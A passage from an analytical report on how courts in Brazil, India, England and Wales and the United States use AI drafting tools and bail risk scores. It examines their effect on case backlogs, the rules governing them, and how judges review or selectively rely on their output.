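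Suits that governments bring to collect unpaid taxes made up 31% of all pending cases in 2023, according to Correio Braziliense (2024). The Supreme Court and the CNJ then told judges to end suits worth up to R$10,000 if there had been no useful activity for more than a year and the court had not notified the debtor or seized any property. Courts ended about 13 million tax suits between October 2023 and July 2025, according to the management report. That is about seven million a year, close to the total increase in case closures of roughly 7.4 million in 2024. Some of those suits would have ended anyway, so the new rules did not cause all of these closures.

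The same suits account for most or all of the fall in the backlog. Pending tax suits dropped by 9.1 million between December 2023 and July 2025, from 26.9 million to 17.8 million. The whole backlog fell by about 8.3 million over a slightly longer period, from 83.8 million at the end of 2023 (CNJ, *Justiça em Números 2024*, 2024) to 75.5 million at the end of 2025. Unless tax suits began to accumulate again in late 2025, the rest of the backlog did not shrink. The CNJ's revisions to its figures make this calculation approximate, but they are too small to change the conclusion that tax suits account for most of the fall.

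AI may have helped courts find suits that met the criteria, since Silva and colleagues found AI tools in use in tax enforcement, but the software would only have applied a policy that people had already chosen. Closing a dormant debt case is also different from deciding a contested one faster.

Several other changes coincided with the growth in AI. Veja's *Judiciário brasileiro alcança recorde de produtividade em 2025* summarises a justice yearbook that credits electronic files and stronger precedents for higher productivity. Panels of judges now make about 90% of their decisions in online sessions that don't require them to take part at the same time. Output was already rising before the latest tools arrived, from an average of 1,554 cases per judge in 2020, when the pandemic began, to 1,932 in 2022. The courts' budget grew by 12% in 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

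The CNJ also sets courts a national target of judging more cases than they receive. In 2025 they judged 102.9% of the number received, according to the CNJ's *Monitoramento da Estratégia Nacional do Poder Judiciário* (2026). The target could raise output without new software. It also gives courts a reason to spend time saved by AI on more cases instead of more careful review.

The Supreme Court's backlog fell 18.8% during Luís Roberto Barroso's two-year presidency of the court, to 19,118 cases in September 2025, the lowest since 1993. MARIA was available for only about the last nine months of his term. The management report attributes the fall to the justices' productivity and to faster handling of appeals, mainly through "general repercussion", a procedure in which the Supreme Court settles a question once and lower courts apply the answer to similar appeals.

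Older AI tools did contribute to that procedure. VitórIA groups appeals by subject and helped the court identify 32 new questions for general repercussion. Victor, which the court began developing in 2018, identifies appeals that raise a question already on the list so that staff can return them to the lower court. Burgos cites an estimate that Victor cut the time for this sorting from 44 minutes of human work to five seconds. But returned appeals still need a decision, so part of the Supreme Court's improvement comes from moving work to other courts.

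### Did faster courts attract more lawsuits?

If AI makes courts faster, people who were put off by the wait may decide to sue, and the new cases could use up the time saved. In Brazil, filings have risen along with closures. New cases increased by 2.5 million in 2024 and reached a record in 2025. Because new tax suits fell by about 1.2 million in 2024, the increase in other cases that year was even larger. Part of the increase came from electoral cases, which rose from about 85,000 in 2023 to 1.3 million in 2024, a year of municipal elections.

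If speed were attracting lawsuits, filings should have grown most where courts sped up most. In 2024 the pattern across the three largest branches was the opposite:

| Branch | Change in closed cases | Change in new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Federal courts | +37.6% | −5.6% |
| State courts | +15.8% | +3.3% |
| Labour courts | +12.3% | +14.5% |

One year is too short for a firm conclusion, since people need time to notice that a court has become faster. Changes in tax and social security policy also affected filings in some branches more than in others. But the incentive to file looks weak so far. The average age of a pending case fell only from four years to three years and seven months, probably in part because courts cleared old tax suits. Filings had also been growing since 2009, long before most of these tools existed. Lawyers who use AI to write claims could increase filings further even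 if courts did not become faster.

### What Resolution 615/2025 requires

The CNJ's first AI rules, from 2020, predated generative AI. They discouraged predictive models in criminal matters, partly because of an American case about a risk score, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. *Resolution No. 615/2025*, dated 11 March 2025, replaced the 2020 rules. It took effect 120 days after publication and gave courts twelve months from publication, until about March 2026, to adapt existing tools.

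Under the resolution, a judge must interpret, verify and review what generative AI produces, and remains fully responsible for the decision. The software must let users inspect the material behind an output and change the result. Courts may not use systems that rule out human review or leave users wholly dependent on the proposed outcome. But the resolution does not limit how many drafts a judge may approve in a day or set aside any time for checking them.

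It divides AI systems into three classes:

| Class | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Predicting crime or reoffending from personal traits to justify a decision; recognising emotions from biometric data | Courts must not develop or use them |
| High risk | Assessing evidence; reaching conclusions on how the law applies to particular facts | Regular audits, continuous monitoring and a published impact assessment |
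| Low risk | Summarising documents; finding precedents; drafting text that a judge supervises and finalises | Registration and periodic review |

The first prohibition seems to bar judges from justifying detention with the kind of risk score American courts use. Drafting tools such as MARIA count as low risk only if the judge supervises and finalises the text, so the classification assumes that human review works. In a court where judges sign drafts with little reading, the tool no longer meets this condition but remains exempt from the regular audits that might reveal the problem. The two classes are also hard to separate, since a draft that explains why a precedent defeats a claim comes close to a conclusion about how the law applies.

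Each court classifies its own tools, although a national AI committee can overrule it. The committee also sets the method and minimum frequency of audits. Courts must report harmful incidents to it within 72 hours and log every use of generative AI in drafting a judicial act. The judge can choose whether to mention that use in the decision, so the parties may not know about it even if auditors do.

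Courts and their training schools must teach judges and staff about the risks and limits of AI. When a court buys a generative system, it must train users before they start using it. Where a court offers no suitable tool, judges and staff may take out private subscriptions, which the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2025) calls a dual-track approach. They must complete training first, must not use the product for high-risk tasks, and must periodically report its use to the local oversight office. If people do report it, the office may learn about the kind of informal use that American courts often cannot see.

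The resolution assigns a lot of work without setting aside money or posts for it. Enforcement is also mild. The committee monitors violations "without a disciplinary nature", though it can set a deadline for correction and refer a case to an authority with power to act. Lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society representatives may speak, but only members from the judiciary and the CNJ may vote.

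There is little evidence on compliance. The Sinapses register shows that courts report many of their systems, but registration is not evidence that anyone checks the output well. Portulans Institute found that civil society has difficulty supervising the tools. Silva and colleagues found that courts measured results unevenly, which raises doubts about their capacity for audits, although the finding probably describes a period before the resolution.

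The CNJ cannot enforce the resolution on the Supreme Court's use of MARIA, because the court is outside the council's authority. Burgos reports that the court's practice of human review matches the resolution. But seven months after the resolution was published, the court had no measure of legal adequacy, and only the court itself could adopt one.

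## India and England and Wales: long backlogs and limits on AI

Brazil's courts responded to a huge backlog by building AI tools. Courts in India and in England and Wales also have long backlogs, so comparing them with Brazil helps test whether a backlog alone leads courts to hand work to AI.

India had more than 56 million pending cases in June 2026, according to rawveg's *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (2026), which is a blog essay, not an official count. Brazil has more pending cases, although India has almost seven times as many people. India therefore has about one pending case for every 26 people, compared with roughly one for every three in Brazil. These totals don't measure how stretched the judges are, which depends on the number of judges and the difficulty of the cases.

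The Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026). Nation.Cymru's *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says* reports that the number has almost doubled since 2020. This figure covers only one criminal court, so it is not comparable with the Indian total.

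### India's draft rules

India's national rules on AI in courts are still a draft. The AI Committee of the Supreme Court of India published the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) on 3 June and later extended the deadline for comments to 15 July. In late November, former chief justice D.Y. Chandrachud was still suggesting changes before the rules become final, according to Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*. The final rules would take effect court by court, with the Chief Justice of India choosing the date for the Supreme Court and the chief justice of each High Court choosing it for that court and the courts below it.

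Mint's *What do the Supreme Court's draft AI rules mean* (2026) traces the draft to the rapid spread of AI in the legal profession and the mistakes that followed, including court orders that cited non-existent judgments. That explains the draft's limits on AI, but the committee also wants courts to use more of it. Under the draft, every court must "actively seek opportunities" to deploy tools that reduce delays, improve access to justice or make administration more efficient. The presumption favours adoption, and anyone who refuses or restricts a tool must record the reasons in writing. rawveg overlooks these provisions in presenting the draft as a refusal to use AI against the backlog.

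The draft treats tasks differently according to how close they come to the decision:

| Treatment | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Allowed with written approval and supervision | Transcription, translation, legal research, summarising documents, checking new filings for defects, scheduling, monitoring the backlog |
| Allowed only as advice that a judge evaluates independently | Output on how to decide a case or what sentence to impose |
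| Banned without exception | Risk scores, predictions of a person's future conduct, assessments of credibility, opaque systems that may affect someone's rights or liberty, rulings based on AI alone |

The draft bars AI from imposing sentences "without mandatory Human-in-the-Loop", meaning human review with a person making the final decision. This is narrower than the ban Mint reports. A tool that recommends a sentence might therefore be lawful, although a separate provision bans tools that predict the outcome of disputes. The draft does not ban AI from drafting judgments. The list of approved uses omits this task, but the list is only illustrative, and a court's AI committee could approve a drafting tool in writing.

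The ban on risk scores is much firmer, because it applies to "any purpose", including bail and the chance that a defendant will flee, and no authority may relax it. It would rule out an AI version of the scores that American courts use at bail hearings. Older tools that use a fixed table of points might fall outside the ban because they do not learn, and the draft defines AI as a system that "infers, learns, and generates" predictions.

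### When Indian officers could skip the check

Under the draft, an officer who uses AI output must take reasonable care to verify it and remains solely accountable for the decision. But the officer may skip verification by recording reasons in writing, and the draft does not specify which reasons are sufficient. An officer with too many AI-written summaries to check in the time available could presumably cite workload, so courts would use the exception most often where staff are short of time.

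Administrative tools do not need a check on every output once the AI Secretariat, a support office that each AI committee would have, certifies them as reliable. Monitoring of the whole system then replaces review of individual cases. This could save a lot of time at little risk if the secretariat tests the tools well.

The draft is stricter about transcripts, which a designated officer must certify, and about translations, which a person must verify. It leaves unclear whether an officer could waive these checks too.

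"Reasonable care" could also mean very different amounts of work. Chandrachud pointed out that a reader can catch a non-existent case in 30 seconds, while an invented paragraph in a real judgment "will pass every casual check". To catch it, someone has to open the judgment and check whether the paragraph is there.

System-level monitoring would require a large new organisation. The draft provides for a permanent, full-time national body at the Supreme Court, with five committees and a research centre. Each High Court would need an AI committee of at least three judges and a secretariat headed by an officer of district judge rank. India has 25 High Courts, so the secretariats would need about 25 such officers, some of whom might otherwise be hearing cases. Courts would also have to keep a register of tools, record harmful incidents, audit every tool at least once a year and train everyone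 who uses AI.

A finance committee would work out the cost with the central government and the High Courts, but the draft sets aside no money. Without funding, courts would have a legal duty to conduct the audits but no money for the staff to carry them out. The draft also requires courts to conduct the audits in-house. This protects confidential files, but courts without technical staff would struggle to do the work. Chandrachud has called for independent audits instead.

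### Kerala's stricter rules and everyday use

Some High Courts have already set their own policies on AI. Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts* describes Kerala's 2025 rules as the most conservative. They prohibit generative AI in drafting judgments and require a person to countersign every AI output. Bombay has concentrated on transcribing hearings and a chatbot for litigants, while Gujarat uses AI to manage its docket and help direct disputes towards settlement outside court.

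Kerala's rules are stricter than the national draft, which neither bans AI-drafted judgments nor requires a signature on every output. Kerala could probably keep them, because the draft lets High Courts add their own directions to a national minimum. But it would have to justify the restrictions in writing and limit them to the concern they address.

Even with these rules in place, Kerala requires courts to use a transcription tool, Adalat AI, to record witness statements, the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reports. That makes the countersignature important, because an appeal court may rely on the written record of testimony. A signature shows that someone took responsibility for the transcript, but not that they compared it with what the witness said.

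Elsewhere in India, many judges use AI to dictate orders and do legal research, according to Jagran, while SUPACE, the Supreme Court's research tool for judges, is still experimental. The Supreme Court's most established tool is SUVAS, which translates judgments. Chief Justice Surya Kant said courts had published more than 83,000 of its translations in 18 languages by 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026). The total shows heavy use, but not how many errors human reviewers found or missed.

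Chandrachud argued for such tools because Indian judges spend time on "dull and routine work" when they should be deciding cases. He said that the best use of AI in a court is "the boring one". On this view, a heavy workload is a reason to automate transcription and translation, but not decisions.

### The backlog in England and Wales and the government's plans

The Crown Court backlog grew by 8% in 2025, and the median age of an open case rose by 14%, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026). The magistrates' courts, which hear less serious cases, ended the year with 379,437 open cases, up 17%. The Crown Court backlog then fell in the first quarter of 2026. The Criminal Bar Association called this the first quarterly fall since 2023 and used it to argue against government plans to limit jury trials (*Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise*, 2026). By the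 end of June, however, the backlog had risen to slightly above its December level.

The government presents AI as a response to these delays. The aims of the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan for Justice* (2025) include reducing court backlogs, increasing prison capacity and improving rehabilitation. In February 2026 the ministry told Parliament that it had inherited a criminal justice system "on the brink of collapse", and warned that the backlog would keep rising even with record funding and no cap on the number of days the Crown Court could sit (UK Parliament, *Court Modernisation*, 2026).

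Most of the court tools are still on trial or in development:

| Tool | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Listing tool | Estimates how long cases will take and helps staff schedule trials | Pilots in the Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts |
| AI legal assistants | Help with research and case analysis in the Crown Court | In development as of June 2026 |
| Justice Transcribe for judges | Turns hearings into transcripts, case notes and documents | Pilot in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber |
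| Justice Transcribe for probation | Records and transcribes meetings with offenders | Available to every probation officer |

The Ministry of Justice announced the legal assistants in *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* and promised trials in "highly controlled environments" before any use in the Crown Court. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants the ministry to evaluate the pilot and publish the results, according to Legal Futures' *AI legal assistants to help speed up work of Crown Court*. The ministry has also considered using AI to process the eight million paper forms the courts service receives each year, according to Legal Futures' *From dispute resolution to listing*.

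In the second quarter of 2026, 25% of Crown Court trials were "ineffective", meaning they did not go ahead on the day and needed a new date. The listing tool could help staff fill courtrooms by giving them better estimates of trial length, but it would not solve other causes of delay, such as prisoners who arrive late. The tool is easy to monitor because the court can compare each estimate with the trial's actual length.

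Justice Transcribe is harder to check. The Justice AI Unit's *Our Work* reports that the tribunal pilot has reduced administrative work and sped up the preparation of decisions, but it gives no figures, and the unit belongs to the ministry promoting the tool. The unit presents the end of manual note-taking as a benefit because judges can give the parties their full attention. But a judge's own notes are also an independent record that could expose a mistake in the AI version. Without them, the judge has to rely on memory or listen to the recording, which takes up the time the tool saved.

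AI is only one part of the government's response. The ministry has removed the cap on Crown Court sitting days and plans to place specialised case-progression staff in every Crown Court. More than 3,800 new magistrates have joined under the current government, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Thousands step forward in record magistrate recruitment drive*. In October 2026, ministers dropped their most controversial proposal, which was to have judges try some cases without a jury.

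The timing also suggests that a backlog gives officials a reason to adopt AI, but that they also need usable software and a budget. The Crown Court's backlog had been growing for years before the action plan of July 2025 and the listing pilots that followed. By then, generative AI had become widely available and the government had decided to fund a dedicated AI unit.

### What 12 UK judges would hand to AI

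Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025), in *Interacting with AI at Work*, asked judges which parts of their job they would hand to AI. They held three one-hour focus groups of two to six judges each. The groups first discussed how judges work without AI, then AI's possible benefits and risks, and then particular tasks. One researcher coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

Five of the 12 judges sat on the UK Supreme Court, one on the Court of Appeal, five on the High Court and one in the County Court. The findings therefore mostly reflect senior judges' views and provide very little evidence about judges in high-volume courts, who have the strongest reason to want help. Supreme Court judges also have judicial assistants who do research for them. With only 12 participants, the study can show how these judges reasoned but not how common each opinion is among judges.

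The judges were most comfortable giving AI routine tasks and tasks that come after the decision, such as proofreading, extensions of time, and summaries of judgments for the public or for children. One judge was happy to let AI handle extensions of time because a mistake there is "reversible". Some judges imagined AI resolving simple small claims entirely. One said there were 1.5 million small money claims a year, most of which never reach a judge. Some also thought AI could recommend sentences. Under the draft rules, Indian courts could accept such recommendations only as advice.

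The judges wanted people to make the final decision in serious cases, such as those that could send someone to prison or take children from their parents. They said that judges can recognise when a logical argument leads to an unjust result, and that people may find it easier to accept losing a case if another person has listened to them. They also doubted that a single AI answer could replace the discussions between appeal judges, who sometimes disagree.

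Opinions on using AI for fact-finding depended on the court. In an appeal, the facts are usually settled, and one judge found it "extremely tedious" to set them out, so AI could help. In a trial court, the judge has to work out who is telling the truth. The County Court judge called finding the facts the main part of the job and was firm that humans should do it.

Most of the Supreme Court judges write their own judgments and did not want AI to write them. The researchers concluded that AI drafting may make more sense in trial courts, where there are more cases and judges may have less time to write. But those judges would also have less time to check the drafts. Even a summary of the facts can conceal a judgement about which witness to believe, although it looks like the easiest part to delegate.

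One of the judges said that there were "real resource constraints" and backlogs in a number of courts, and welcomed anything that improved productivity without losing the essence of justice. All the judges agreed that there is sometimes an impossible amount to read. One was certain that AI could save 10% of their time by summarising the paperwork and suggesting the right answer. Suggesting an answer would save more time than a summary alone, but it raises the Los Angeles judge's concern about seeing an answer too early.

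Several judges had tested AI on cases they knew well and received plausible but wrong answers. In one test, the tool found the right case but reported the opposite of what the court had decided. Another judge tried Microsoft's Copilot on a set of documents and would not trust it to summarise anything unfamiliar. The American early adopters whom the National Center for State Courts interviewed had reached a similar conclusion. These tests date from early 2025 or before, and AI models have improved considerably since then, so the judges' complaints about accuracy may be out of date.

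The judges' worry about skills applies however accurate the software is. One judge explained that browsing the case papers sometimes turns up a detail that does not fit, which someone reading only the AI's summary would miss. Another worried that junior judges who use AI to generate model answers would not learn to criticise those answers. If so, a court that uses AI to save time now could have weaker reviewers later. Supreme Court judges said that when a human assistant prepares a chronology, they still go back to the original documents to write the judgment. A judge could treat an AI chronology the same way, but this takes time that a busier court may not have.

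Some of the judges wanted better evidence. One suggested giving AI to a random half of judges and comparing how often higher courts overturned each group's decisions. Another objected that collecting enough data would take "500 years". A court could get an answer sooner by planting known errors in test files and counting how many the judges catch.

Judges in England and Wales also have their own guidance. One participant said that judges "have to check everything that goes out in their name", and Solovey and colleagues note that 2023 guidance from the Lady Chief Justice and other senior judges states the same principle. The guidance makes clear who is responsible for mistakes but doesn't give judges more time to look for them.

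### Who decides, who pays and who checks

India's draft leaves adoption to judges, while in England and Wales the ministry leads and judges control how courts use some of the tools.

| | India, under the draft rules | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Judge-led committees at the Supreme Court and each High Court | The ministry plans and develops tools; judges control listing and how hearings run |
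| Who pays | Not settled; a committee would assess the budget with the central government | The ministry |
| Who checks each output | The officer who uses it, with exceptions | The judge or member of staff who uses it |
| Who monitors the tools | The courts' own AI secretariats | A steering group of senior ministry officials |

Computer Weekly reports that the ministry planned to give its AI unit more than £12 million extra in the 2026–27 financial year. The steering group that manages the risks includes officials from areas such as policy, data, security and the courts service. The ministry therefore pays for the tools, hopes they will cut the backlog and oversees their risks. Officials who have promised shorter delays may find it hard to stop a tool that saves time but makes too many mistakes.

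Judges provide some protection against this. The ministry accepts that listing is their responsibility, so it describes the listing tool as support for their decisions. But this division of roles could leave a gap in monitoring, because a judge sees the errors in individual cases while the ministry holds the data that could reveal a pattern.

India's draft would close that gap by giving both jobs to the courts, and it would protect judges from ministry pressure. But it would not separate promotion from oversight. The national body would have to "regulate and promote" AI, and the same High Court committees would approve tools, encourage their use and order the audits. The judges on those committees would presumably also have their own cases to hear.

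## Bail hearings in four American courts: how judges use risk scores under time pressure

India's draft rules would ban AI risk scores from bail decisions, but in many American courts, judges see such a score at the hearing where they decide whether to jail a defendant until trial. By 2022, courts throughout eleven states and in 228 counties elsewhere used these scores. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), the sociologist Sino Esthappan studied how judges in four large urban courts use them when they have little time.

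### A decision in about five minutes

A bail hearing takes place within a few days of arrest, while the defendant is still legally innocent. The judge can order detention, release the defendant on a promise to return (known as release on recognizance), or set conditions such as cash bail, a curfew or electronic monitoring. Defendants who are detained can lose their jobs and homes.

Before a bail hearing, the judge has only the police account of the arrest. At the hearing, a pretrial officer presents the risk score and explains it if necessary. The prosecutor and the public defender then summarise the evidence and recommend an outcome, and the judge talks through the main factors before ruling. People who work in these courts told Esthappan that a hearing lasts between 30 seconds and 15 minutes, most often five minutes. Because up to three other people speak in that time, the judge may have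 only a minute or two to consider the score. In Utah, however, judges make the first decision from documents, without a live hearing, according to *Triage Score* (2026).

Dozens of jurisdictions have adopted the Public Safety Assessment, one of the risk tools whose results a judge may receive. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues explain in *The Intuitive-Override Model* that it uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history and conduct. It rates the risks of missing court and of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violence. Each jurisdiction then converts the ratings into a recommendation.

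The four counties Esthappan studied, in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West, each used a different tool. The Midwestern county's tool relied on age, charges and criminal history, while the other three also counted drug or alcohol use and education or employment. Pretrial officers prepare the scores. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work and found that officers can override recommendations too.

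Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges (44%) assigned to pretrial hearings in the four counties, a high share for a group that rarely talks to researchers. The interviews were held by video and averaged 52 minutes. Esthappan also interviewed 11 pretrial officers, 18 public defenders and 17 prosecutors, and observed 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern county. Esthappan used the interviews with officers and lawyers only as background, so the published findings are based mainly on what judges said about themselves.

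The same judge often cited a score in one case and set it aside in the next, depending on which pressure the judge faced. Esthappan had expected some judges to welcome the scores and others to dismiss them.

### Many cases and little information

Presiding judges, who run the courthouses, expect their colleagues to get through a long list of cases. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Smith, described the hearings as "fast and furious" and said the reports arrive as the clerk calls the case. Judges in three of the four counties also spoke of a shortage of public defenders, which meant that some defendants had no lawyer to give the judge facts about their case.

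Judge Brown described two ways of using a score. When he has time and the score suggests detention, he looks for the reason behind the number and decides whether he agrees. When he has run into court without preparing, he skips most of this case-level review. He opens the file, goes straight to the number and uses it to guess what the prosecutor will ask for, which gives him "one less thing that I have to worry about".

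Judge Williams was more selective. She doubted her county's score because it relied partly on defendants' interview answers and the full criminal history was not always available. She still found very high and very low scores useful, but not those in the middle. Using only the extreme scores saves effort, but they can also be wrong, and a mistaken entry in a defendant's record may have made a score extreme.

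Judge Johnson saw the shortage of time as a reason to promote the tool. When he arrived in the Midwestern court, the priority was to get through the calendar, and he championed risk assessment as a neutral source of information in addition to the two lawyers. His account links a shortage to support for the tool more directly than most of the evidence from American courts does, but it doesn't explain why the county adopted the tool, only why he was enthusiastic about it.

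### Two legal duties that conflict

The law requires judges to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions that will bring a defendant back to court. Judges most often departed from a score when they thought it exaggerated or understated the danger.

Judge Garcia departed from risk scores in both directions. She described a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack cocaine, whose high score led pretrial services to recommend the strictest conditions. She rejected the recommendation because the score reflected a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched her use a standard script to rule on six cases in thirty minutes. In the seventh, a defendant with a low score faced a felony charge involving an extended magazine, which lets a gun hold more ammunition. Garcia interrupted the public defender's argument for release and ordered detention, explaining that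 the charge outweighed the score.

Judge Miller used the charge to decide when the risk score mattered. When a judge already planned to release a defendant on recognizance, Miller advised following the score because it would be "more accurate than your gut". In other cases, Miller treated the score as a guide that a judge sometimes has to depart from. But if the score is more accurate than instinct, it is most useful when the two disagree, and those are the cases in which Miller felt freest to depart from it.

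These decisions also reflected shortages outside the courtroom that neither a more accurate score nor more time to study it would have fixed. Judge Davis said she used restrictive measures more often than she wanted to because her county had no mental health clinic and nowhere for homeless people to go.

### Fear of the next headline

A judge's decision may reach the news if the person released then hurts someone, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have returned to court without trouble. Judges in the Southern and Western counties also stood for re-election. Those in the South talked about a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making any decision that might appear in it the next day.

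Judges can place some of the blame for an unpopular decision on the risk score. Judge Hall admitted using the score as a justification "to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". When a victim wanted the defendant locked up, he would explain that the law and the score guided his decision. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was politically inconvenient, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and briefly gave their own reason.

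Other research supports the idea that publicity changes decisions. In a 2023 working paper cited by Esthappan, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges became more likely to make harsher decisions than the scores indicated after prominent events, such as the arrest of a released defendant in an unrelated case for a violent crime.

Public scrutiny can also make judges check more. Judge Thomas prepared carefully for hearings for fear of seeming inattentive to the public, and because the prosecutor might not mention everything in the file.

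Esthappan concludes that judges used scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The examples support the claim of selective use better than the claim that its purpose was punitive. Hall cited a score to defend releasing someone, Garcia rejected one score to be more lenient and another to be stricter, and Miller considered the score when planning a release. Since the study did not measure outcomes, it cannot show whether selective use led to more detention overall.

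### Why selective use is not automation bias

A judge with automation bias starts from the score, so wrong decisions occur where the tool is wrong. A judge who uses scores selectively often has a view of the case already and cites the score if it fits. Wrong decisions then occur where the judge's first impression is wrong, and the tool cannot correct that impression because the judge disregards scores that contradict it.

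A judge can cite or dismiss a risk score without checking it. Suppose an officer records someone else's missed court date against a defendant, which raises the defendant's score. A judge inclined to detain the defendant cites the high score, while a judge inclined to release them dismisses it as exaggerated. Neither finds the mistake, but court records would show that the first judge followed the tool and the second overrode it. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that judges review scores carefully.

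Some departures from a score are good oversight. In the gun case, Garcia departed from the score because of the weapon, which her county's tool did not count, and supplying such facts is the main reason to keep a judge in charge. But she would be using the score selectively if she looked for missing facts only when she disliked it. The interviews cannot show whether she did, because judges more readily remember and explain cases in which they disagreed with a score than cases in which they accepted it without question.

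Judge Brown's hurried method comes closer to automation bias, since he doesn't read the rest of the file. But he skips it for lack of time, and Jovchevski and colleagues might not count that as bias. He also already investigates the score when he can.

### Did time pressure change how judges used the scores?

Brown's account is the study's best evidence that judges check risk scores less thoroughly when they are short of time, because he compares his own behaviour with and without time to prepare. But it is one judge's description of what he tends to do. Esthappan did not record how many cases each judge had on a given day, how long each judge spent on the score or whether the resulting decisions were right. All four courts were large and busy, so the study had no quieter court for comparison.

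The judges may have presented themselves favourably, since it is easier to blame a crowded calendar than to admit ignoring a tool or relying on it. Court administrators approved the research and sometimes referred judges to Esthappan, which may have brought in judges who were comfortable discussing the subject.

Some of this behaviour would probably continue even if the judges had half as many cases. Hall would still have to answer to victims, and Garcia would still think that a score should take the weapon into account. Differences between the counties also point to causes other than workload. Judges in the Southern county were more sceptical of the scores, and they barely knew the pretrial officers who prepared them. In the Northwestern and Midwestern counties, where bail reform had become a political dispute, judges worried more about how the public would see the scores.

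Esthappan suggests analysing courtroom transcripts to measure how scores affect decisions. Transcripts could also show whether judges ask fewer questions about a score late in a long session, which would test the effect of time pressure more directly than an interview.

### Earlier interviews found resistance

Researchers had already found judges who paid little attention to scores. The sociologist Angèle Christin began studying three American criminal courts and one French one in 2015. *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (Stanford News, 2017) reports that many judges and prosecutors did not use the tools. Some distrusted the tools because private companies had built them, and a former prosecutor considered the input data controversial. Esthappan notes that judges in one Southern court saw the scores as a way to supervise them and reduce their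 professional skill. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) found similar neglect of a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania.

These judges gave reasons that had little to do with workload. If anything, time pressure should have made a ready-made score more attractive to them. But time pressure does not always lead judges to defer to a score, because a busy judge who distrusts it can ignore it as quickly as accept it.

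In interviews published in 2021, DeMichele and colleagues found more support among judges in three cities that had adopted the Public Safety Assessment early. All saw some value in it, and some liked having a quick summary on a busy day. But even its strongest supporters tended to use it to confirm a decision they had already reached, and recommended it mainly for less experienced colleagues. Judges were ready to override it in cases involving domestic violence, weapons or mental illness. One guessed that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool about 60%, and the two together about 80%. System-level monitoring would supply the local data that several judges asked for on how accurate the tool and their own instincts were.

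In *What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?*, a 2019 survey covering 30 jurisdictions, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations. This agreement does not show that the scores influenced the judges, who might have made the same decisions without them.

### Lawyers as checkers

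Lawyers use scores selectively too. For *Practitioner Perceptions of the Use and Utility of Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Terranova, Ward and colleagues held 14 focus groups in 2018 with 109 officers, judges, lawyers and administrators in six counties. One magistrate complained that lawyers cite the score when it favours them and ignore it when it does not. The magistrate called this "completely aggravating" because the judge got no help from either side.

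A lawyer with a reason to challenge a score may find a mistake that a hurried judge would miss. New Jersey law requires judges to consider the score alongside other information. In *Risk Roulette*, Robson (2024) observed lawyers there challenging a score's variables, its calculation and its accuracy for a particular defendant. Robson also analysed more than 560 cases and found that these arguments helped explain how judges resolved conflicts between the risk score and the official release recommendation. When lawyers did not make these arguments, the usual patterns in judges' decisions appeared less often.

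This makes the shortage of public defenders in three of Esthappan's counties more serious. A defendant without a lawyer is unlikely to know which entries raised the score or how to dispute them. A lack of defence lawyers could therefore let more errors in scores go unnoticed, even in a court with enough judges, though neither study measured how many errors lawyers catch.

### What New York's records add

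*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) analysed court records of 251,917 arraignments, or first court appearances, from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool predicts only whether a person will return to court, and it recommended release on recognizance for 88% of defendants.

| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judge granted release | Judge followed a recommendation to release |
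|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% |

These figures do not suggest that judges deferred to the tool in serious cases. But Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges had considered the recommendation at all. Judges may have ignored the tool in every case and happened to agree with it more often on minor charges.

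Judges were less likely to follow release recommendations for defendants with previous convictions, past warrants or unstable housing. The tool had already taken those facts into account, so judges who held them against a defendant were in effect counting them twice. New York law complicates this criticism because it requires judges to consider other factors, including some that the tool omits.

In violent felony cases, judges departed from the tool's release recommendations more often when the defendant was Black. When the tool recommended release, judges granted it to 26% of Black defendants and 43% of white defendants. The gap of 17 percentage points fell to 9 after Goh and colleagues accounted for other differences between the cases. The tool had recommended release at nearly the same rate for both groups, so this disparity arose in the judges' decisions, which are supposed to be a safeguard.

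Judges in the Bronx followed 72% of recommendations to release people charged with nonviolent felonies, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Goh and colleagues adjusted their comparison of the boroughs for charges, demographics, criminal history and year, but not for how many cases a judge heard that day. Workload could therefore explain part of the gap, as could local habits or the policies of each borough's prosecutors.

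## Pennsylvania and Virginia: risk tools that add work for court staff

Other people often have to gather the facts behind a risk score, or write any report it requires, before the score can help a judge. In Pennsylvania, a sentencing tool would have required county probation officers to write extra reports, but nearly all the judges in a 2023 study ignored it. In Virginia, officers cannot calculate a bail score until jail staff arrange an interview with the defendant, and some officers suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had refused interviews to save effort.

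### Pennsylvania's sentencing tool

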